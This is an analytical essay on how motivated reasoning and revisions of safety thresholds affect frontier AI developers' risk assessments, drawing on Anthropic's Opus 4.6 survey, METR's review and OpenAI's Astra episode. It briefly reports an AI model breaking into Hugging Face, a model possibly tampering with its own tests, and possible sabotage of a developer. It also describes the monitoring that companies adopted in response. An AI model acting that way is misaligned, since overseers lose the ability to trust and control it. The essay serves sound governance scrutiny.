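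In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from a series of cards, all unfavorable, and could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. Participants who liked the student kept turning over cards to look for favorable information, while those who disliked the student soon stopped. A safety team would be doing the same thing if it investigated a worrying score for two weeks but accepted a reassuring one the same afternoon.

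Dawson and her colleagues found that unwelcome claims can make people reason better. They gave 44 students a questionnaire that classed each of them as high or low in emotional volatility. Each student then tested a claim about a group of monks and rabbis, for example that everyone high in volatility had died early. They saw four cards, each showing one man's volatility on one side and his age at death on the other. The visible sides read "high", "low", "early death" and "late death", and the students could turn over two. The right choices were "high" and "late death", because only those cards could prove the claim false. When the claim implied that people like them died young, 46% of students solved the puzzle, compared with only 10% when it concerned the other type of person.

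Scrutinizing bad results is therefore often good reasoning, but good results should get the same scrutiny and don't. Telling staff to try harder to be accurate may not help much, since earlier researchers had found that offering money for correct answers did little to improve performance on this kind of puzzle. But the participants in these experiments were students spending a few minutes on a puzzle, and professional evaluators have more time and colleagues who check their work. The experiments show that wishes can affect how people handle evidence, but not how large the effect is in a company.

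Unequal scrutiny can produce a biased result even if every judgement is correct. Suppose a team has 20 studies. Ten suggest that a model is dangerous, ten suggest that it is safe, and four in each group have disqualifying flaws. If the team checks only the unwelcome studies, it correctly excludes four and is left with six suggesting danger and ten suggesting safety. An auditor who looked only at the excluded studies would agree with every exclusion. To find the bias, the auditor would have to check the studies that the team kept.

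The choice of question can also introduce bias before anyone collects evidence. Asking whether a model can carry out an entire cyberattack alone will usually produce a more reassuring answer than asking how much time it would save a skilled attacker. Both questions are legitimate, but a team that rigorously answers only the first could miss most of the danger.

One reasonable argument for treating results unequally is that surprising results are more often wrong. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 models, about six in seven of the models the test flagged were safe, while fewer than 1% of those it cleared were dangerous. A perfect second test would be worth about 8.6 for each flagged model, because it would usually rescue a good product. It would be worth only about 0.9 for each cleared model, even though the loss from releasing a dangerous one is so large. A developer with a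 limited budget should therefore spend more of it on rechecking flagged models.

This argument doesn't justify everything motivated reasoners do. It justifies extra checks on results that are probably wrong, whether they are favorable or not, so a team that relies on it should be as suspicious of a surprisingly good score as of a surprisingly bad one. It also doesn't justify counting only the second result because it was better.

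Companies may find bias hard to discuss because people hear "biased" as an insult. MacCoun (1998) notes that we tend to accuse people of bias with righteous indignation, as if the researcher had broken a moral rule. A scientist accused of bias is likely to defend their integrity, which may be sound, when the useful response would be to recheck the favourable studies.

### Policy-based evidence

Critics of government policy call research that follows a decision "policy-based evidence". The epidemiologist Michael Marmot asked in the title of a 2004 British Medical Journal article on alcohol whether Britain had evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence. Researchers had concluded that making alcohol more expensive and harder to buy would reduce harm, but the government's new strategy for England made little use of either measure. Marmot argued that this was more than a failure to read the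 research, because scientific findings reach busy people who already have strong views, and their willingness to act affects how they see the evidence.

Two years later, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee told the government not to pick evidence to support a policy it had already agreed, or commission research to justify one. The committee accepted that ministers may sometimes have good reasons to act without evidence or against it, but wanted them to say so openly. Frontier developers could adopt this rule with little effort. A company that releases a model for commercial reasons despite an inconclusive assessment could say so, and readers would know not to treat the assessment as the reason for the release.

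Policy-based evidence is mostly what Boswell calls substantiating use. But her 2009 book, *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, is about what organisations gain from expertise, and does not explain how well-meaning officials come to produce such one-sided material.

In 2009 the criminologist Alex Stevens worked alongside a team of British civil servants, and he published his observations in 2011. The officials were strongly committed to using evidence, but they had far too much of it, and much of the academic research didn't answer the questions they faced. They dealt with this by using evidence to tell persuasive stories. They cut out methodological doubts and looked for a "killer chart" that would persuade people. A good story helped a policy win acceptance and helped the career of the official who told it.

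These officials had to reduce a large amount of material to something a minister could use, and the parts that complicated the story were the easiest to leave out. None of them had to suppress a finding. A developer's staff face a similar task. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, runs to over 200 pages. Few executives will read all of it before a launch, so whoever writes the summary has to decide which doubts to include.

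Holger Strassheim and Pekka Kettunen asked in a 2014 article when evidence-based policy turns into policy-based evidence. They attributed the shift more to institutions and political context than to individual bad faith. If they are right, one government could use a study to reach a decision while another used the same study to justify a decision it had already made.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaping fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The design had made such a fire possible for decades.

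The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod, written between 2001 and 2005, should have caught this. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the work. A project team at the ministry managed it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE's staff listed the hazards in each part of the aircraft, then had to assess how serious each one was and whether existing protections were enough.

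BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation that someone do further work. When it handed over the results in 2004, it presented the task as complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately kept quiet about how much remained. The ministry's project team accepted the work without examining it properly and later dealt with the remaining hazards on an inadequate basis. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports.

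Some of this was plain misconduct, and Haddon-Cave described the affair as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". But he also found that the misconduct was easy because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after more than 30 years of flying. People who already believe an aircraft is safe have no reason to investigate its unresolved hazards, so the safety case became a matter of completing the paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

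Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but much weaker than it seemed. If a design flaw destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average, there is still about a 37% chance that it will destroy none in a given 30 years. Engineers write a safety case partly to find dangers that have not yet caused an accident, so the absence of accidents can't show that the work is unnecessary.

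Frontier developers have much shorter records to rely on, but they sometimes reason in a similar way. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to fix the software that tested it. A model with hidden bad goals could in principle have tampered with its own tests. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it had found no evidence of such goals and believed that its standard training rarely produces them. Anthropic is probably right, but it was using a belief about the model's safety to support the tests of that safety. Unlike BAE, Anthropic told its readers about the problem.

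### Can safety cases be fixed?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that engineers who have to show in a safety case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look instead for ways it could be unsafe, as in traditional hazard analysis. She also complained that advocates had little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander, who study safety engineering, described a broader problem in 2017 that they called "probative blindness". Some safety activities make people more confident without giving them much information about whether the system is safe. One way to spot these is to ask whether the activity could have changed anyone's beliefs. BAE's hazard analysis could have, since it found dozens of unresolved hazards, but it no longer could once people who were already sure of the answer received a summary that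 left them out.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers have long known about these failures and that good practice avoids them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a system. They point out that Tim Kelly, a leading developer of the method, was already criticising "shelf-ware" in 2008. They recommend starting the safety case when development begins and updating it until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that firing birds at it is only one of many checks.

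This is a good answer to Leveson for Nimrod, because BAE was writing a safety case for an aircraft designed decades earlier. Redesigning the aircraft would have been expensive, so everyone had a reason to hope BAE would find no serious dangers. With a new system, a team that finds a danger early can often remove it cheaply, so it may be less reluctant to look for one.

The same defence is awkward for AI developers. According to Feakins and colleagues, most work on safety cases for frontier AI concerns the moment of deployment, with little on earlier choices such as which data to leave out of training. Developers then argue that a system is safe because they "cannot find issues" with it. Feakins and colleagues think this would be unacceptable in any other safety-critical industry. They credit AI researchers with rigorous tests and do not accuse them of wanting rubber stamps, but warn that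 the approach could become paper safety by accident.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence of risk throughout development. The two sides may be describing the same ideal, but the difference matters when time is short, because a team that has to argue for safety will look for different evidence from a team that only has to report what it found.

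Starting early also doesn't stop engineers from wanting a good result. After two years of work on a design, they have more to defend than they had at the beginning. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change what people look for, but the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. An influential early paper on safety cases for AI, by Clymer and colleagues, proposed reviewing a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Even so, the proposal would have the advantage of giving somebody the job of arguing that the system is dangerous.

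### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, an ability its safety framework treated as a capability threshold. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 performed too well for them to do so. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and the model scored 0.61. On another, it used an experimental setup to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

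These scores did not prove that the model could do a researcher's job. Anthropic had designed the tests so that a low score would be reassuring and a high one would call for a closer look. It based that closer look mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the company could release the model with the protections it chose, but complained that the company now depended on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He thought every other company's system was worse.

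In the survey, 16 people judged whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not chosen "unlikely". According to the system card, several of them had given other answers that didn't seem to fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The system card reports that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's summary was that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

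Checking inconsistent answers is sensible, and some of the five had probably misread the question. But some of the other eleven might have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. The system card doesn't mention any follow-up with them. If Anthropic contacted only the five, these follow-ups could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it, however fairly it conducted each conversation.

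Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* used the survey to support the larger claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate for that conclusion. METR completed the review in April under terms that let Anthropic veto its publication.

One of METR's main objections was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen it. This answer may be good enough for deciding whether a model has probably crossed a threshold, but it can't establish that a risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

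The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance. Its title mentioned the higher safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and staff read in its opening that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate the model's capabilities, but classed it as a minor issue, along with the small sample.

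METR also classed the follow-ups as a minor issue. It noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no reason, from what Anthropic shared, to think that anyone had strongly pressured the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic's account of the result was also slightly wrong. One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true but doesn't make the answer a "no". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic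 to correct the report.

A deeper problem was that even a correct answer to Anthropic's question could leave the danger it worried about unexamined. Anthropic worried that AI could speed up research so much that it upset the balance of power or got out of control, but it asked whether the model could fully replace a researcher. METR pointed out that progress could accelerate enormously without full automation, for example if AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

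Some weaknesses in the evidence did not favour the company. METR doubted that staff can judge how much AI helps them, partly because of its own trial, published in 2025, in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by about 19%. This kind of error would make staff overestimate a model. Anthropic also reported the highest score from any version of Opus 4.6 on many of its dangerous-capability tests, a deliberate bias towards caution.

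Despite its objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It also found some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence useful, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR's agreement is good evidence that Anthropic reached the right answer, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February, because the months of public use came after the release.

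The episode does not show that anyone at Anthropic acted in bad faith. Much of what outsiders can criticise comes from the company's own system card. There, Anthropic reported the original 11–3–2 split, called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. The summary of the risk report is more confident and describes the model as "far from" being able to automate research in key fields. Both statements can be true, because automating whole fields is much harder than replacing one junior employee. But a reader who saw only the summary would miss how unsure Anthropic was about the easier task.

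The survey probably had little effect on whether Anthropic released the model. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, it would have needed a level of security that it already had in place and a report arguing that it had reduced the risks from a model with bad goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on judgements like this one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the launch. A different survey result might therefore have delayed the release by a few days, but Anthropic would not have had to build anything new.

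## Capability thresholds revised as models approach them

Nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the capability threshold it had surveyed its staff about, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, keeps only a higher threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

A company can keep its decision the same without changing the assessment if it changes the standard instead. Suppose it has promised not to release a model that scores above 50% on a test of some dangerous ability, and its new model scores 55%. If it raises the limit to 60%, it can release the model and truthfully report that the model passed. The staff tested carefully and reported honestly, but their result had no effect on the decision. A company can also remove a category of risk from its standard, accept weaker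 safeguards for models above the threshold, or replace a promise to stop with one to explain its decision.

The timing of a revision is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company acting in good faith would also revise its thresholds as models approached them. Developers wrote many of their thresholds before any model came close, and they learn what a threshold means in practice when one does. Anthropic's first framework called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought that level justified the safeguards.

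### Four tests for a revision

A company that changes a standard before a model's official test may still be reacting to the model's performance, because staff often have scores from unfinished versions long before the official result.

A company that revises its standards because it is learning should sometimes find that they were too lax and tighten them. If honest revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen the standards, five in a row would all loosen them only about 3% of the time. But if the company had deliberately started with cautious standards, so that 70% of honest revisions loosened them, the probability would be about 17%.

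One test is whether the company published its reasons for changing a threshold. If it did, outsiders can check the argument and ask whether it would have been just as good a year earlier. This test is easy to pass, since a company can find a respectable reason for almost any change.

I give the most weight to whether the revised threshold applies to a model already awaiting release. A company that judges that model by the old threshold can't use the revision to justify releasing it, so it gives up the main benefit of changing the rules late.

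### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The second version, published in April 2025, allows it to release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The two versions measure different things, so the change is less of a retreat than it sounds. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, which it now calls a "flawed" approach. It now measures what the model can do without safeguards and assesses the safeguards separately. A very capable model with good safeguards might have passed under either version. But executives have more discretion under the new one, because they judge whether safeguards are "sufficient" instead of reading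 a score.

Under a new clause, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

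OpenAI set these conditions in advance, which is better than improvising them after a rival's release. But its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are enough. A rival's release could therefore make that judgement more lenient without OpenAI using the clause or announcing anything. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August and September notices about Astra.

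OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi strongly opposed this change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The revised framework gave much more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered this a big improvement but objected that the framework says too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

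The revision does fairly well on the tests. OpenAI (2025) said in a February update for the Paris AI summit that it was already revising its risk thresholds, so a result in April did not prompt the work. o3 and o4-mini, which it released in April, were below High in every category and didn't need the new permission to release High models. OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

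### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic changed a security standard much closer to a release. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards in its framework, included security against model theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

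Anthropic said the chemical and biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. Anthropic may be right about the most likely route, but one employee who stole the model and posted it online would also give large numbers of people a copy without safeguards.

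This revision does badly on three of the four tests because Anthropic probably knew most of its results for Opus 4 by then, the change loosened the standard, and it applied to the model about to be released. Outsiders can't tell whether the change affected the release without knowing whether Anthropic's security already met the old wording. If it did, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 on the same day without the change. The company was also giving Opus 4 stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, so the change made a new requirement less demanding without removing any protection already in use.

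On 31 March, Anthropic had dropped another commitment, to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Tests for ASL-4, for example, would have had to be ready when a model first needed ASL-3. The company said that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The point about levels is sensible, but Anthropic would have had to meet the old commitment within two months.

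### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The biggest change in version 3.0 was to Anthropic's commitment to pause. Anthropic had previously called its framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. It now lists the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

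Anthropic's old commitment to pause had an exception from the start, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe the promise to pause was binding.

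Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both require strong or clear evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

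The revision has mixed results on the tests. According to Anthropic, no developer had yet had to choose between pausing for safety and keeping up with less careful rivals, so it was changing its promise before it had to keep it. But by Karnofsky's account, the prospect of a pause was already putting pressure on the company's assessments. Anthropic also knew that it could barely rule out the automated research threshold it was removing. Crossing that threshold would have required a report, which Anthropic had already written for Opus 4.6, so removing the threshold matters more for later models.

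Anthropic made four more revisions by July 2026, tightening some commitments and loosening others. Version 3.1 stated that the company might pause even when its framework did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand external reviews of risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.4 required Anthropic to give fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all regular-clearance staff as before, and to disclose when it had redacted something from the public version.

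Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also revised the remaining threshold for automated research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its previous pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Suppose progress would have slowed from 100 units a year to 40 without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 100. Progress would be two and a half times as fast as it would be without the tools, but this would not cross the threshold because the overall pace had not increased.

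Anthropic argues that progress would probably continue at the same pace in this situation, whereas it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration. This is a defensible definition of the danger, but the company attributes the change to issues that came up "in discussion" and does not say whether any of its models would have crossed the threshold under a different reading. Publishing its current models' results under both the old and new wording would let outsiders judge whether the change mattered.

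### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, eleven days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated back to 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". But it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 under the existing framework, while the rewrite was under way.

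OpenAI therefore did not move the threshold to suit Astra, but it could choose when to apply the Critical label. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards only if a model was Critical. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra in August and continued the training and evaluations that met its stricter controls. It formally called the model Critical only in the notice that also declared the safeguards sufficient, so Astra was never officially Critical before OpenAI had settled on its safeguards. In OpenAI's defence, it had tightened its controls on 7 August without waiting for proof that the model was Critical.

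There is good evidence that OpenAI was learning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. A company that only wanted an easier standard would be unlikely to adopt such an expensive requirement.

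OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework as of early December 2026. If the final version requires the same safeguards for Critical models that OpenAI used for Astra, OpenAI may have concluded that those safeguards worked well, or it may have written the standard to fit a release it had already made.

| Revision | Was the result known? | Which way did the standard move? | Were reasons published? | Did it apply to a pending model? |
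|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Probably not when work began | Both ways | Yes | Yes, but the models were below High |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Probably | Looser | Yes | Yes, Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Yes, for automated research | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Yes | Not to Opus 4.6, which was already out |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Unclear | Both ways | Yes, briefly | Unclear |
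| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | Stricter in practice, new text unpublished | Yes | Not to Astra's Critical designation |

Both companies gave reasons every time, so that test does little to separate these cases. Who approves a revision may matter more. OpenAI revises its framework through the same process it uses for releases, so the same executive can approve both a model and the standard for judging it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust.

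### Should a developer promise to pause alone?

Supporters of Anthropic's change argue that a promise the company can't keep makes its assessments less honest. Williams and Freund compare three options. The first was to keep the promise and pause, which in Anthropic's view would have ended its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The second was to keep the promise and use the exception, which would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third was to drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

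A second argument is that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and its rivals' models carry an independent 4% chance, for a total of nearly 5%. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals' risk stays at 4%, the total falls to 4%. But if customers and researchers move to less careful companies and the rivals' risk rises to 5.5%, the pause has increased the total risk. The pause helps only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than about one percentage point.

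Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect, and it probably differs between dangers. Someone who wants help with a weapon can switch to another company's model, so a pause by one developer may prevent little misuse. But if a model might sabotage its own developer, pausing work on it removes that danger even if rivals have dangerous models of their own. The argument against a unilateral pause is therefore weaker for misalignment than for misuse.

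The main objection to dropping the promise is that a standard can't constrain a company that changes it whenever it becomes inconvenient. A public promise has some force even without a legal penalty, because breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a risk report admitting high risk while justifying a release would not get the same reaction. Other companies may follow, since many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

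If every developer refuses to pause until the others do, none of them will. Anthropic argues that governments or independent bodies should therefore hold all frontier developers to common standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for collective action among developers combined with government intervention. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument. They also suggest promises Anthropic could keep without other developers, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

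OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 showed that a leading developer can pause some work without waiting for its rivals. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Pausing may also harm a company less than it fears. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. But OpenAI's main training pauses lasted only weeks, and by 28 August the company had restarted the large run it had held back. Anthropic's old framework could have required a pause lasting years, which no frontier developer has tried.

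## Releases that assessments delayed, restricted or stopped

A developer can act on a bad result without pausing its research, by adding safeguards, letting fewer people use the model, delaying its release or not releasing it. The table covers 20 flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind launched or withheld between January 2025 and November 2026. It sorts them by the assessment's strongest visible effect, meaning a public change that the company linked to test results or to the model's capabilities.

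A flagship here is a model that its developer offered, or planned to offer, as one of its most capable. The list of 20 flagships excludes small models, special modes such as Deep Think and some updates, and includes no Google model after February 2026.

| Model | Date | Visible effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | None | No linked change |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | None | Kept existing safeguards |
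| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None | Test details came out after release |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | None | Below High in every category |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Added safeguards | First model with ASL-3 protections |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Added safeguards (doubtful) | Treated as High in biology |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | None (doubtful) | Crossed the cybersecurity alert threshold |
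| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | None | Kept ASL-3 protections |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | None | Safeguards largely unchanged |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Added safeguards | First treated as High in cybersecurity |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None | Kept ASL-3 protections |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None | Below every critical capability level |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Narrower access | Selected organisations only |
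| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Added safeguards (doubtful) | Stronger cyber protections |
| Mythos, later version | June 2026 | Added safeguards (doubtful) | More cautious version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Added safeguards | New detectors for cyber misuse |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Narrower access (doubtful) | Selected organisations only |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Later date, narrower access | Also gained new safeguards |
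| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | Withheld | Did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Added safeguards | Refusals adjusted after jailbreak tests |

Nine of the 20 releases show no effect from the assessment, seven gained safeguards, three had narrower access or a later date, and OpenAI withheld one. Four of the 11 apparent effects are doubtful. OpenAI had already introduced biological safeguards with an earlier product before GPT-5. The entry for GPT-5.5 relies on OpenAI's general statement that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026. The only evidence for the two later Mythos models is a brief news item and a blog post.

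The "none" rows can also be misleading. Google may have responded to Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity results without saying so publicly. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for earlier models, and those safeguards were partly a response to earlier assessments. A model can pass without any visible change because its predecessor's protections are still adequate.

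Only two of the nine models from 2025 show an effect, compared with nine of the 11 from 2026. Assessors may have found little to object to until models became more dangerous, or companies may simply have become keener to talk about safety.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed a non-flagship model that anyone would be able to download and run. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the second delay in four weeks to allow more safety tests. OpenAI could not take the model back once people had copied it, so testing before release mattered more than usual. But the Chinese company Moonshot had released a strong rival, Kimi K2, that same week, which may have given OpenAI a commercial reason to keep working on its own model.

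### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include software that checks conversations as they happen and blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under its ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, so concern for its reputation, pressure from rivals and the political climate can't easily explain why only Opus 4 got stronger protections. Anthropic could be less confident that Opus 4 was safe. It might still have decided months earlier to give its largest model stronger protections whatever the tests found. But if the tests did matter, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 on the same day with fewer safeguards had the results been more reassuring, as it did with Sonnet 4.

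In April 2026, Anthropic placed a harsher restriction on Claude Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's framework had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no threshold required the restriction. Two months earlier, the company had put Opus 4.6 on general sale. It would presumably have done the same with Mythos if Mythos had been no better at hacking than Opus 4.6.

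There were other reasons to limit access. Large models are expensive to run, and calling a product too dangerous for the public also advertises how powerful it is. Some of Anthropic's investors apparently didn't think the warnings were good advertising. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that they wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about doom, although another investor found the warnings credible.

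In June, Anthropic released what Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) calls a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. The government may have had more influence over what happened next. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), describes Washington "pulling the plug" on Mythos and its sister model Fable that month, and a return in July that involved the government. The blog post is thin evidence, and an intervention in June could not have caused a restriction in April.

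### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 for at least two reasons, the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's conclusion that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". According to Axios, he spoke in the same week that OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, which it did only on the night of 6 August. The slowdown had therefore probably begun before the Astra result, as a response to the break-in.

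After 7 August, the Astra result led OpenAI to extend its new monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false, and the company expects them to pause the work if they can't. At launch, OpenAI applied a similar system to customers' use of the model with tools, which it said came at "significant compute cost".

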